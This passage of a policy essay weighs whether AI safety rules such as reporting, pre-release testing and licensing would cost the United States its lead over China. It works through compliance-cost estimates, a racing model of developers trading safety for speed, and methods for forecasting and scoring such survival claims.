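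The first two examples show that a well-run review is faster than a badly run one, not that a review is faster than no review. An AI agency as quick as today's FDA would hold each model for ten months, which is longer than most estimates of the American lead. Tesla benefited from a rule that created demand for its product, which a safety test does not do. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main catalyst for growth, but the survey was about digital assets, not AI.

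He grants that bad rules do harm. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

His most relevant evidence comes from China. Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE chatbot for about six months during a mandatory security assessment. Later, most leading Chinese models passed in weeks, once companies knew what paperwork to submit. Chinese companies might have gained on American ones faster without these checks, but they still narrowed the gap with the checks in place.

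On the third assumption, Abiri argues that racing without rules would make cyberattacks, AI-assisted bioweapons and uncontrollable AI more likely. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) similarly argue that a military that lowers its safety standards to adopt AI sooner may end up with unreliable systems that adversaries can exploit. They also point out that American engineers set limits on nuclear risk during the arms race with the Soviet Union. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most 100 deaths a year per million people.

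Abiri shows that racing is dangerous, but unlike Starr, who gave a numerical limit, he does not estimate how much danger a given rule would remove or compare that reduction with the danger of coming second. He has therefore not shown that the third assumption is false, though its defenders have not shown that it is true either.

### Alexander's estimate

In 2023 the newsletter Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?* said that audits and reporting would have a "minimal impact" on the pace of research, but gave no figures. Scott Alexander, a blogger who sympathizes with the AI safety movement, supplied some two years later in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. His estimate has six steps:

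1. The United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, which is worth a lead of one to two years.
2. Current proposals would make the largest developers publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for dangerous abilities and report what they find. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, spend perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year, so a company might spend $25 million.
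3. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add a thousandth at most.
4. People who work at AI companies told Alexander that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay. They suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 percent.
5. The next round of demands, for outside audits and chips that reveal their location, might add another 1 percent.
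6. If training costs 2 percent more, a tenfold advantage becomes 10 ÷ 1.02, or about 9.8.

Alexander did not convert this loss into time, but a rough estimate is possible. If each doubling of the compute advantage adds the same number of months to the lead, a 2 percent loss shortens the lead by ln 1.02 ÷ ln 10, or about 0.9 percent. For a lead of one to two years, that is three to six days.

Gan's more elaborate model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives a similar answer. In it, companies race from AI that can automate programming to AI that outperforms the best human scientists, which takes 18 months at full speed. A company that lost 2% of its research computing power would finish about three days later.

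The weakest input in Alexander's estimate is the price of training. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that training programs for 2026 models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and projects $1 billion to $3 billion per model in late 2027. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites a prediction of about $1 billion for 2024 models and $10 billion for the next generation. All of these figures are well below $25 billion.

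If training costs $1 billion, the $25 million of testing adds 2.5 percent to the bill. With the tenfold allowance for staff and delay, testing adds 25 percent. The American advantage would then fall from 10 to 8, and the lead would shrink by five to ten weeks instead of a few days.

That is probably too gloomy. A final training run is only part of what a company spends on developing a model, and the employees Alexander consulted may have meant 1 percent of that total. Still, the cost could be ten times what he says. He considered this possibility and answered that other policies matter far more. He says that letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China would cut the American advantage from 10 to 30 times down to about 2 times.

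Alexander also thinks some safety rules could help the United States stay ahead. SB 53 makes large developers disclose how they protect their models from theft, and chips that reveal their location would be harder to smuggle. Disclosing a security plan doesn't guarantee that the plan is good, but a single theft could shrink the lead more than years of paperwork would.

He makes an exception for laws like Colorado's original AI act. Rules on thousands of schools, hospitals and small businesses could slow the diffusion of AI in ways a compute advantage would not make up for. Someone who thinks diffusion decides the contest should worry more about those laws than about tests on frontier models.

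### What compliance costs

Measured compliance costs are hard to find, so both sides usually cite forecasts. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats two for the EU AI Act, Europe's general law on AI. One study put compliance at up to 17 percent of an AI system's total cost, and another at up to €400,000 for some types of system. The estimates date from 2021 and 2024, before companies had to comply with any of the Act. For a model that costs $1 billion, 17 percent would be $170 million, hundreds of times the other figure. Neither forecast was specifically about frontier models, so neither is a good guide to how far the law would set back a company like OpenAI.

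California's SB 53 leaves out the duties most likely to cause delay. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 dropped SB 1047's requirements for safety procedures before training and annual outside audits. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They have 15 days to report a serious incident and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

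The heavier duties in SB 53 fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that this covers five to eight companies. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). *SB 53 FAQs* puts the cost of the smallest training run that SB 53 covers in the high tens of millions of dollars, so a company that can afford such a run can also afford to write a report about it.

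Critics of regulation give higher estimates. In an American Enterprise Institute article, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) looked at a federal rule proposed under President Biden that would have made developers of advanced models report to the government every quarter. Officials expected the reporting to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours for each of 15 companies. Trade groups said this was far too low. Rinehart asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer, and they estimated 280, 380 and 1,140 hours for the first year.

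Even 1,140 hours is only about seven months of work for one person. One technology executive thought the rule could cost a company up to $815,500 a year, which is less than a tenth of 1 percent of the cost of a $1 billion training run. If these numbers are the critics' strongest evidence on reporting by frontier developers, they support Alexander.

Rinehart's most alarming figure is a cost of $210 billion over ten years for California privacy rules on automated decisions. It assumes that all 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law would have to comply and would hire contractors at market rates. Rinehart prefers a lower estimate of $31 billion to $49 billion and calls all the estimates "heroic".

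Even the lower totals are hard to reproduce. California's economists expected the automated-decision rules to cost $835 million in the first year and up to $250 million a year after that, or at most about $3.1 billion over ten years, but Rinehart gets $18 billion to $28 billion from the state's numbers. In any case, most of the businesses that would pay are not building frontier models.

### Reports, tests, licenses and pauses

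When a company has to wait for permission, money is a poor measure of how much oversight slows it down. Waiting can shrink a lead in two ways. If every American model comes out a month late while research continues, an eight-month lead falls to seven months and stays there. If a rule slows the research itself by 10 percent, the lead keeps shrinking, as it would under Amodei's plan, and disappears in just under seven years.

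| Kind of oversight | Example | Likely delay | Does research stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | California and New York frontier laws | Days | No |
| Testing before release | June 2026 executive order | About a month per model | No |
| Licensing | China's security assessments | Weeks to six months, or longer if the agency is slow | Only if developers need a license to train |
| Development pause | A complete halt | A month for every month it lasts | Yes |

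The June 2026 order is the closest the United States has come to general testing before release. It encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before the public gets them, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). An earlier draft asked for 90 days. A consultant quoted in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* says Trump put off signing the 90-day version after objections from the industry, including from David Sacks.

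The length of the review was worth arguing about, since 90 days is more than a third of an eight-month lead and 30 days is about an eighth. But the delay affects customers much more than national security, because government agencies would already have the model during the review and the developer could use it to build the next one. An official who fears a Chinese military advantage therefore has little reason to object to a 30-day test, unless the testers leak the model.

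The effect of licensing is harder to estimate because it depends heavily on the agency and on what companies need a license for. Requiring a license to release a model has much the same effect as requiring a longer test, but requiring one to train a model could slow research directly by leaving expensive chips idle while officials review the application.

In Gan's model, a company that halves its research computing power takes 22.1 months to cover the stretch that would otherwise take 18, a delay of about four months. The delay is this short because Gan assumes that halving the computing power cuts research speed by only about 30 percent, and that the company keeps adding chips in the meantime.

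A rule that minimized the companies' shared losses would be much stricter. Gan calculates that it would lengthen the 18 months to 69 and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. The 75 percent is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, and Gan also tries 25 percent. No published estimate of the United States' lead is close to the 51 months this rule would add, so a slowdown that long would need China to take part.

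### A break-even example

By the formula at the start, a rule that adds Δp to the chance of losing the lead can still be worth having if it takes enough, Δq, off the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the catastrophe would be five times as bad as losing the lead. Then the rule pays if

Δq > Δp ÷ 5.

If a rule raises the chance of losing the lead by 2 percentage points, it is worth adopting if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.4 points. If the lead is so thin that the rule raises the chance of losing it by 30 points, the rule must cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 6 points to be worth adopting. The same 30-day test could fall into either case, depending on whether China is eight months behind or one month behind.

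The result depends heavily on the factor of five, which people have good reasons to dispute. Someone who thinks Chinese domination would be permanent might call the two outcomes equally bad, and the rule would then have to remove 2 points or 30. Someone who expects a catastrophe to kill everyone and a lost lead to last a year might use a factor of a thousand.

The example also treats the two dangers as separate. If a careless Chinese project took the lead, the chance of catastrophe might go up, so an American rule could add to the danger abroad while removing one at home. But a rule that keeps spies out of data centers could reduce both dangers.

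China's response is missing too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that would both suffer if either lost control of a superintelligent AI, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. Δp would be smaller than it looks if an American rule made China more willing to slow down, and larger if China took the rule as a chance to speed up.

The example covers only one rule. Ten rules that each add 2 percentage points to the chance of losing the lead could together add nearly 20, even if each one passes the test by itself. Legislators would need to consider the combined effects of all the rules, including the ordinary benefits of AI they would delay and the ordinary harms, such as fraud, they would prevent.

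### Why racing teams skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses a simple model to show why developers might not take care without a law, despite how bad a catastrophe would be.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

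A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and everyone gets 0 after a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity and ranges from 0, when the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety slightly has a better chance of winning, but its AI is more likely to fail if it does win. Armstrong and colleagues found that the two effects balance when

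*s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25 percent. With five teams it is 70 percent. Each team accepts more danger than it would like because most of the harm from its own caution, in the form of a rival's victory, falls on itself.

More information can make disaster more likely. If the two teams know their own capabilities but not each other's, the chance of disaster rises from 25 to 50 percent, because a team that knows it is weak gives up safety for speed. If everyone's capability is public, it rises to about 52 percent. The stronger team then sets its safety at its lead divided by *e*, the level of enmity between the teams, because if it were any more cautious, the weaker team could overtake it by taking a bigger risk. With a lead of 0.2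 and full enmity, it chooses a safety level of only 0.2. But public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than skill.

People seem to behave somewhat like the weak teams. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and reports that falling behind drove them toward the unsafe choice. But the risk in that game fell on the player who took it, while a real disaster could harm everyone.

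Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, two companies continually adjust their speed and can respond to each other. If a company can hide its progress for a while, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, so an understanding to go slowly is harder to sustain. The results differ largely because teams in the older model choose once and cannot retaliate. AI companies release new systems every few months and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide to whether they should reveal what they have built.

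Enmity in the older model, *e*, is the inverse of the ratio in the break-even example. If disaster is five times as bad as losing, *e* is 0.2. With two teams, μ = 1.5 and public information, the chance of disaster is then 13 percent, compared with 52 percent when losing is as bad as disaster (*e* = 1). A politician who persuades a country that nothing could be worse than losing to China raises *e*, which in this model makes disaster more likely.

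Armstrong and colleagues did not include a government in their model, but adding one is easy. If a rule required complete safety from every team, every team's score would be *c* − 1, and the most capable team would still win. If the rule bound only an American team while its Chinese rival stayed at a safety level of 0.75, the American team would need a capability lead of more than 0.25 to win.

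## How could forecasters test a survival claim?

A testing law is worth having only if the danger it removes outweighs the added risk of losing the lead. Forecasters can estimate that risk, record their estimates, and later check how accurate they were.

Suppose that in January 2027 Congress is considering a bill that would make developers give government testers 30 days with each new frontier model before releasing it. An opponent says, "If this testing law passes, China will take the lead." The bill and the opponent are imaginary, but politicians have said much the same about real bills. A committee could test the claim in seven steps:

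1. Split it into dated questions that somebody can settle.
2. Ask what is probable, and not only what is possible.
3. Work out how often similar things have happened before.
4. Allow for the interests of whoever is making the claim.
5. Forecast the outcome twice, with the law and without it.
6. Ask what evidence is coming and what it would cost to wait for it.
7. Publish the forecasts and score them.

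### Questions that somebody can settle

The opponent gave no date and did not define "the lead", and the definition could decide the answer. In October 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). That index suggested China had nearly caught up, while Epoch AI's index has usually shown a gap of several months.

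*Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027*, a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, uses an even looser definition. The 37 people who answered gave it an 81 percent chance, and it has already resolved as "yes". But a "yes" required only that China have a frontier model, not the best one.

For the testing bill, the committee could ask:

- Will a Chinese model have the highest score on Epoch AI's index at any time before January 1, 2029?
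- If so, will an American model retake first place within six months?
- How many months behind will the best Chinese model be at the end of 2028?
- By how many days will the law delay the average American release in its first year?

The question about delay is the most useful because it would be answered soonest and would test the opponent's reasoning. If releases slip by 30 days and companies keep training in the meantime, the opponent needs another explanation of how the law would put China ahead. The survival argument also depends on the loss being permanent, which the question about retaking first place would test.

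Even a carefully worded question can miss the event people care about. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts to estimate when the United States, Britain or the European Union would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. The survey closed on June 10, and two days later the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

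### What is probable

The claim that "China could take the lead" is hard to prove wrong because it is true in almost any year and under almost any law. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead*, from an investor's website, makes a similar claim: "Yes, a Chinese lab could take a visible frontier lead."

Words that seem to express odds can be almost as empty. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability*. In March 1951, a National Intelligence Estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked Kent what odds that meant, he said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had agreed on the wording, what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged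 from 20 percent to 80 percent.

Kent and a colleague drew up a chart to prevent this:

| Phrase | Probability | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

They wanted analysts to save "possible" for events whose odds they could not estimate, and never to put a modifier in front of it. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought the chart gave language a false precision, and it never became standard. The poets had a point, since a number can look more scientific than the evidence behind it. But if one person says 20 percent and another says 80, a reader can at least see that they disagree. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed how people understood words of probability and found general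 agreement on "probable" but a lot of disagreement about others.

Analysts who forecast both what could happen and what probably will can still mislead by emphasizing the worst case. In 1999 the intelligence agencies described what rival countries "could" do with missiles as well as what they would most likely do. According to the Arms Control Association article, the agencies gave more prominence to the worst case, including a warning that Iran could test an ICBM in the second half of the next decade, which it did not do.

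The opponent of the testing bill said that China "will" take the lead, which on Kent's chart means a probability of at least 93 percent. The committee should ask whether the opponent meant a probability that high. If the opponent meant 40 percent, the claim is less dramatic but much easier to defend.

### Base rates

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. People who start from one are less likely to be swayed by a vivid story, but they have to choose which cases are comparable, and different choices can give very different rates.

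One choice is China's own record. By Epoch AI's index, no Chinese model led the world in 2023, 2024 or 2025. That does not make the chance zero. A standard rule, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, says that if something has not happened in *n* years, the chance that it will happen in the next *m* is

*m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1).

With *n* = 3 and *m* = 2, this gives 33 percent. The rule assumes that nobody knows anything else, so it is only a starting point.

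The lead changes hands much more often between companies. On the same index, OpenAI had the top score in April 2025, xAI in July, OpenAI again in August and Google in November, although some of the gaps were within the margin of error. At that rate, the lead would almost certainly change again within two years. But all of these companies are American and can buy the best chips, while Chinese companies mostly can't. Between July and December 2025, the best Chinese score stayed at about 145, while the best American score rose from about 147 to 154.

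The ten famous survival alarms suggest a low figure, though famous alarms tend to be mistaken. The most relevant base rate would be how often countries have lost a technological lead soon after passing a safety-testing law, but nobody seems to have counted these cases.

| Comparison cases | Base rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Years in which a Chinese model led | 0 of 3, or 33% over two years by Laplace's rule | Very short record |
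| Changes of leading company in 2025 | 3 in about seven months | All the companies were American |
| Ten famous survival alarms | Deadline roughly right in 1 | People remember the mistakes |
| Countries that passed testing laws | Unknown | No list exists |

The committee should not average these figures, because some of the comparisons are much closer than others. A forecaster who relied mainly on China's own record and adjusted slightly downward for the chip shortage might start at 30 percent. The spread in the figures is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure of the answer.

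### Allowing for the source's interest

The opponent may represent AI companies that would have to obey the law. The more likely the opponent would be to give the same warning if there were no danger, the weaker the warning is as evidence.

Bayes' rule shows how much a warning should change a forecast. If *p* is the chance of the danger before the warning, *r* is how often the source warns of real dangers, and *f* is how often it warns of false ones, the new chance is

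(*p* × *r*) ÷ (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 proposed laws would let a rival take the lead. A trade group warns about 90 percent of those, or 270, and about 60 percent of the 700 harmless ones, or 420. Of its 690 warnings, 270 are right, or 39 percent. A warning should therefore raise the committee's estimate of the chance that a law would let a rival take the lead only from 30 percent to 39 percent.

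Now suppose a more careful source also warns about 90 percent of the dangerous laws but only 15 percent of the harmless ones. It gives 270 correct warnings and 105 false alarms, so each warning has a 72 percent chance of being right. Both sources catch the same number of real dangers, but the careful one deserves much more attention because it gives fewer false alarms.

The trade group's silence would change the forecast more than its warning would. The group stays silent about 30 of the dangerous laws and 280 of the harmless ones, so if it did not object to the testing bill, the chance of danger would fall from 30 percent to about 10 percent. A warning from a group that warns about every law would not change the forecast.

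The committee would have to estimate these rates from the source's record, for example by checking which earlier laws the source opposed and what happened after any of them passed. That could be difficult, because many of them never passed. The committee should also avoid counting one warning several times. If five companies quote the same trade group's estimate, that is closer to one warning than to five.

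It isn't always obvious which estimate would serve a speaker's interests. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic put the American lead at six to nine months. A small lead makes the tighter chip controls that Anthropic wants seem more urgent, but a large one could suggest that the existing controls are working. The committee also needs to apply the discount for self-interest to groups that want the law and say it would have no downside.

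### With the law and without it

The 39 percent is a forecast for a world in which the law passes, so it doesn't show whether the law would be to blame. If forecasters would give China 37 percent without the law, the country has a serious problem, but the law accounts for only two percentage points of it.

The committee therefore needs two conditional forecasts: the probability of the outcome if Congress passes the law, and the probability of the same outcome if it does not. Forecasters have judged policies in advance before. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes a project in which professional forecasters judged how likely various measures for building trust between nuclear powers were to succeed. An earlier project by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology used crowd forecasts to explore three scenarios for American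 and Chinese AI, according to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future*.

People can also bet on conditional questions. A trader might pay 12 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the law passes and China takes the lead. If the law doesn't pass, the trader gets the 12 cents back. The price shows roughly how likely traders think China is to take the lead if the law passes.

The law may not be the cause of the difference between the two forecasts. Dynomight's blog post *Prediction market does not imply causation* jokes that a market would expect the blog's readers to be unusually charming and good-looking, but not because they read the blog. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* explains that a conditional probability describes what to expect if you observe something, which may differ from what would happen if you did it.

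In this case, Congress might be more willing to pass the bill when the American lead looks comfortable. Suppose that a comfortable lead and a thin one are equally likely, and that the other chances are these:

| | Comfortable lead | Thin lead | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress passes the law | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| China takes the lead, with the law | 12% | 60% | 22% |
| China takes the lead, without the law | 10% | 50% | 42% |

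The law raises China's chance of winning by 2 points when the American lead is comfortable and by 10 points when it is thin. Yet honest forecasters who knew all this would give China a 22 percent chance if the law passes and a 42 percent chance if it doesn't. The law would appear to cut the danger nearly in half, because Congress would mostly have passed it when the country was already safe. If Congress instead acted only after a startling Chinese breakthrough, the law would look more harmful than it was.

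One remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each size of lead, which in this example would reveal the true effects. Alexander (2026) similarly suggests in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a forecast about causes is basically a combination of many conditional forecasts. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 combinations, far too many to ask people about, but an AI forecaster could work through them. At least one company is trying something like this, though nobody has yet studied how well it works. The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute plans to do so with a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing, and see what happens.

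Random selection can also solve the problem. If Congress decided by lottery whether to pass the law, its decision would not depend on the size of the lead. No legislature will do that, but an agency could randomly choose which models wait 30 days and which wait 10. This would show how much testing delays developers, but not whether the delay helps China.

### Waiting for better evidence

Some evidence about the testing bill should be available soon. Companies that have followed California's reporting law, or given the government early access under the June 2026 executive order, know how many days this delayed them. Forecasters will also be able to tell from new Chinese models whether the gap is still shrinking.

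Waiting for evidence makes sense if the chance that the evidence changes the decision, multiplied by the harm of a wrong decision, is greater than the harm of the delay. Suppose a wrong decision would do 10 units of harm, and three more months of evidence would have a 1 in 5 chance of preventing it. Waiting would then prevent an expected 2 units of harm, so Congress should wait if the delay would do less harm than that.

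The side that wants a change has more to lose by waiting. The testing bill is not law while Congress waits, so its opponents have no reason to demand a quick vote, and its supporters have to explain what might go wrong in those three months. With a bill to override state AI laws, the people who say China is catching up are the ones who want a change, so they would have to show what harm a few months of state rules would do.

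Few people who claim urgency give enough detail for this calculation. Anthropic says in its paper on 2028 that the opportunity to secure a large lead "will not necessarily remain open for long". The committee could ask what will close it and when.

A committee with only an afternoon could get several independent forecasts, though they could all be wrong. For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) spent $8 to have an AI system estimate the chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. In five minutes it produced an estimate of 7 percent, citing 212 sources. A rival system estimated 8.8 percent, and a skilled human forecaster estimated 5 to 10 percent.

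### The Brier score

Forecasters have usually measured their accuracy with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

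The intelligence agencies mostly forecast numbers of missiles rather than probabilities, so applying the score to their forecasts requires a hypothetical example. Suppose that in early 1960 two forecasters answered four questions about how many ICBM launchers the Soviets would have in mid-1961. One trusted the official estimates of 100 or more, and the other doubted them. The CIA later counted four launchers.

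| Question | Answer | Trusting forecaster | Score | Doubting forecaster | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1? | Yes | 100% | 0.00 | 90% | 0.01 |
| At least 10? | No | 95% | 0.90 | 60% | 0.36 |
| At least 50? | No | 90% | 0.81 | 30% | 0.09 |
| At least 100? | No | 80% | 0.64 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Average | | | 0.59 | | 0.12 |

The trusting forecaster would have done better by saying 50 percent every time. But the four questions overlap, so this is one mistake counted three times, and the doubter may have been lucky. Forecasters would need to answer dozens of separate questions before we could tell skill from luck.

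The score rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70 percent chance of happening can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.30 by claiming to be certain it will happen. Politicians usually face the opposite incentive, since an exaggerated warning gets more attention and few people check it later.

A committee should compare forecasters only on the same questions, because anyone can get a near-perfect score by predicting that the sun will rise. It should also publish the forecasts and the rules for settling them before the vote, so that nobody can reinterpret them afterward.

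### How good are forecasters?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has probably done the most to answer this question. Over about two decades he collected some 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and in 2005 he reported that the average expert did little better than chance. Simple rules, such as assuming a trend would continue, did better than the experts.

His later results were more encouraging. A team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won a forecasting tournament on world events that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The team found that some volunteers were consistently much better than others and that training, teamwork and frequent updating helped. They called the top 2 percent "superforecasters". *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers now define the term in various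 ways, often as the combined judgment of a group of expert forecasters. Most of the tournament's questions ran for months rather than years, so its results are weak evidence that anyone can predict who will lead in AI in 2035.

The same people have done badly on AI. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist, paid forecasters to predict how well the best model would do on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. They expected it to solve 12.7 percent, and many thought anything above 20 percent extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The best model solved about 50 percent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in Steinhardt's experiment, which ran until 2023, the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself made the best calibrated forecasts, meaning that their probabilities most closely matched how often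 the predicted events happened.

A bigger study started in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the study's 38 questions that have come due. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and specialists 24.6 percent. In July 2025, an AI system performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given only a 2.3 percent chance that this would happen by 2025.

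The participants did overestimate progress in at least one technology, expecting green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was. Across all subjects, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group did better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. A committee should therefore ask many people, use the median, and compare it with the trend.

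Recent results show the same problem with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports panelists' predictions of the longest software task that an AI model would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began on April 20, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

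In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one that year. An OpenAI system solved one in September, so a 5 percent forecast received a Brier score of 0.90.

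Forecasters who underestimated how good AI would be could still be right about China, because the lead is a difference between two countries. If they underestimate American and Chinese models equally, the errors cancel out. Their forecasts of the lead would be wrong if a surprise happened in only one country, such as American AI suddenly speeding up American research.

AI forecasters have improved quickly. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that in 2023 GPT-4 did not do significantly better than someone who always said 50 percent. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters on the website Metaculus scored higher than AI systems in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although one of the gaps could have been due to chance. By July 2026, several systems were statistically level with superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's test, according to the institute's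 *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute had last surveyed superforecasters in 2024, so it estimated how they would have done on newer questions.

Assessing the testing bill requires the kinds of forecasts that AI systems are worst at. Alexander reports that they did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts still thought they were worse than top superforecasters at such questions. Like people, AI systems have also underestimated AI progress.

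### Current forecasts of the gap

Several forecasters have published odds on Chinese AI. Sentinel, a group that watches for global catastrophes, has made two such forecasts, and traders on the betting website Polymarket set the odds on *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31*.

| Forecaster | Question | Forecast | Made in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Will a Chinese model score at least 160 on Epoch AI's index by March 2027? | 73% | Summer 2026 |
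| Sentinel | When will an open-source model match Anthropic's Mythos? | December 15, 2026, on average | April 2026 |
| Polymarket | Will a Chinese model have the highest score on Arena on December 31, 2026? | 8% | May 2026 |

The 73 percent and the 8 percent are compatible. Sentinel chose 160 as roughly the level of Anthropic's Fable, which was already available by June 2026, so a Chinese model could reach it in March 2027 and still be nine months behind. One of the forecasters thought a chip shortage was the most likely reason a Chinese model would fall short of 160. The Polymarket question is about taking the lead, but only a few thousand dollars were at stake, so one trader could have moved the price.

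The Council on Foreign Relations' *How experts think AI will change the global balance of power* reports a survey of experts on how concentrated frontier AI will be in 2035. More than 65 percent of the experts said a major open-source release would spread frontier AI more widely. They were not very confident in their forecasts.

None of these forecasts compares a world with a testing law to a world without one. Legislators need that comparison most, and a committee could commission it for much less than a single company spends on lobbying.

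### Secrets, rare disasters and forecasts that change behavior

Officials may say their evidence is secret, and when it is, outside forecasters will be missing something important. The government could ask forecasters with security clearances to answer the same questions and publish only their probabilities, which would reveal little about sources. If the cleared group said 70 percent and the public group said 30, Congress would know the secrets mattered and could ask to see them. But secret evidence can be wrong, and a newspaper reported in 2013 that Tetlock's superforecasters were about 30 percent more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to secret evidence.

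Forecasts of rare catastrophes are harder to test. Suppose the true chance of a disaster in some year is 1 percent, and a forecaster says 0.1 percent. That tenfold error adds only 0.00008 to the forecaster's expected Brier score, so it would be hard to detect without hundreds or thousands of similar cases. The usual substitute is to score forecasters on questions that resolve within two years and trust the most accurate ones more on the rest. But in the study that began in 2022, short-term accuracy had almost no relationship with participants' views on long-term risks, so researchers could not use it to decide which of those views to trust.

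A forecast can also change what it predicts. If forecasters gave China a 70 percent chance of taking the lead, Congress might tighten chip controls and prevent it, or Chinese leaders might decide that the lead was within reach. Forecasters can partly deal with this by stating which policies they assume will stay the same and voiding the question if those policies change. They can't do much about a government that reacts to the forecast in secret.

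### A survival claim for oversight

Suppose a supporter of the same bill says, "If we don't pass this law, AI will cause a catastrophe." This claim also lacks a date and a definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of major risks specifies both. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. A disaster of that size would be terrible but would not threaten a nation's survival.

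The survey also asked about an AI catastrophe that would kill more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median expert's answer depended on how fast AI advanced before 2030:
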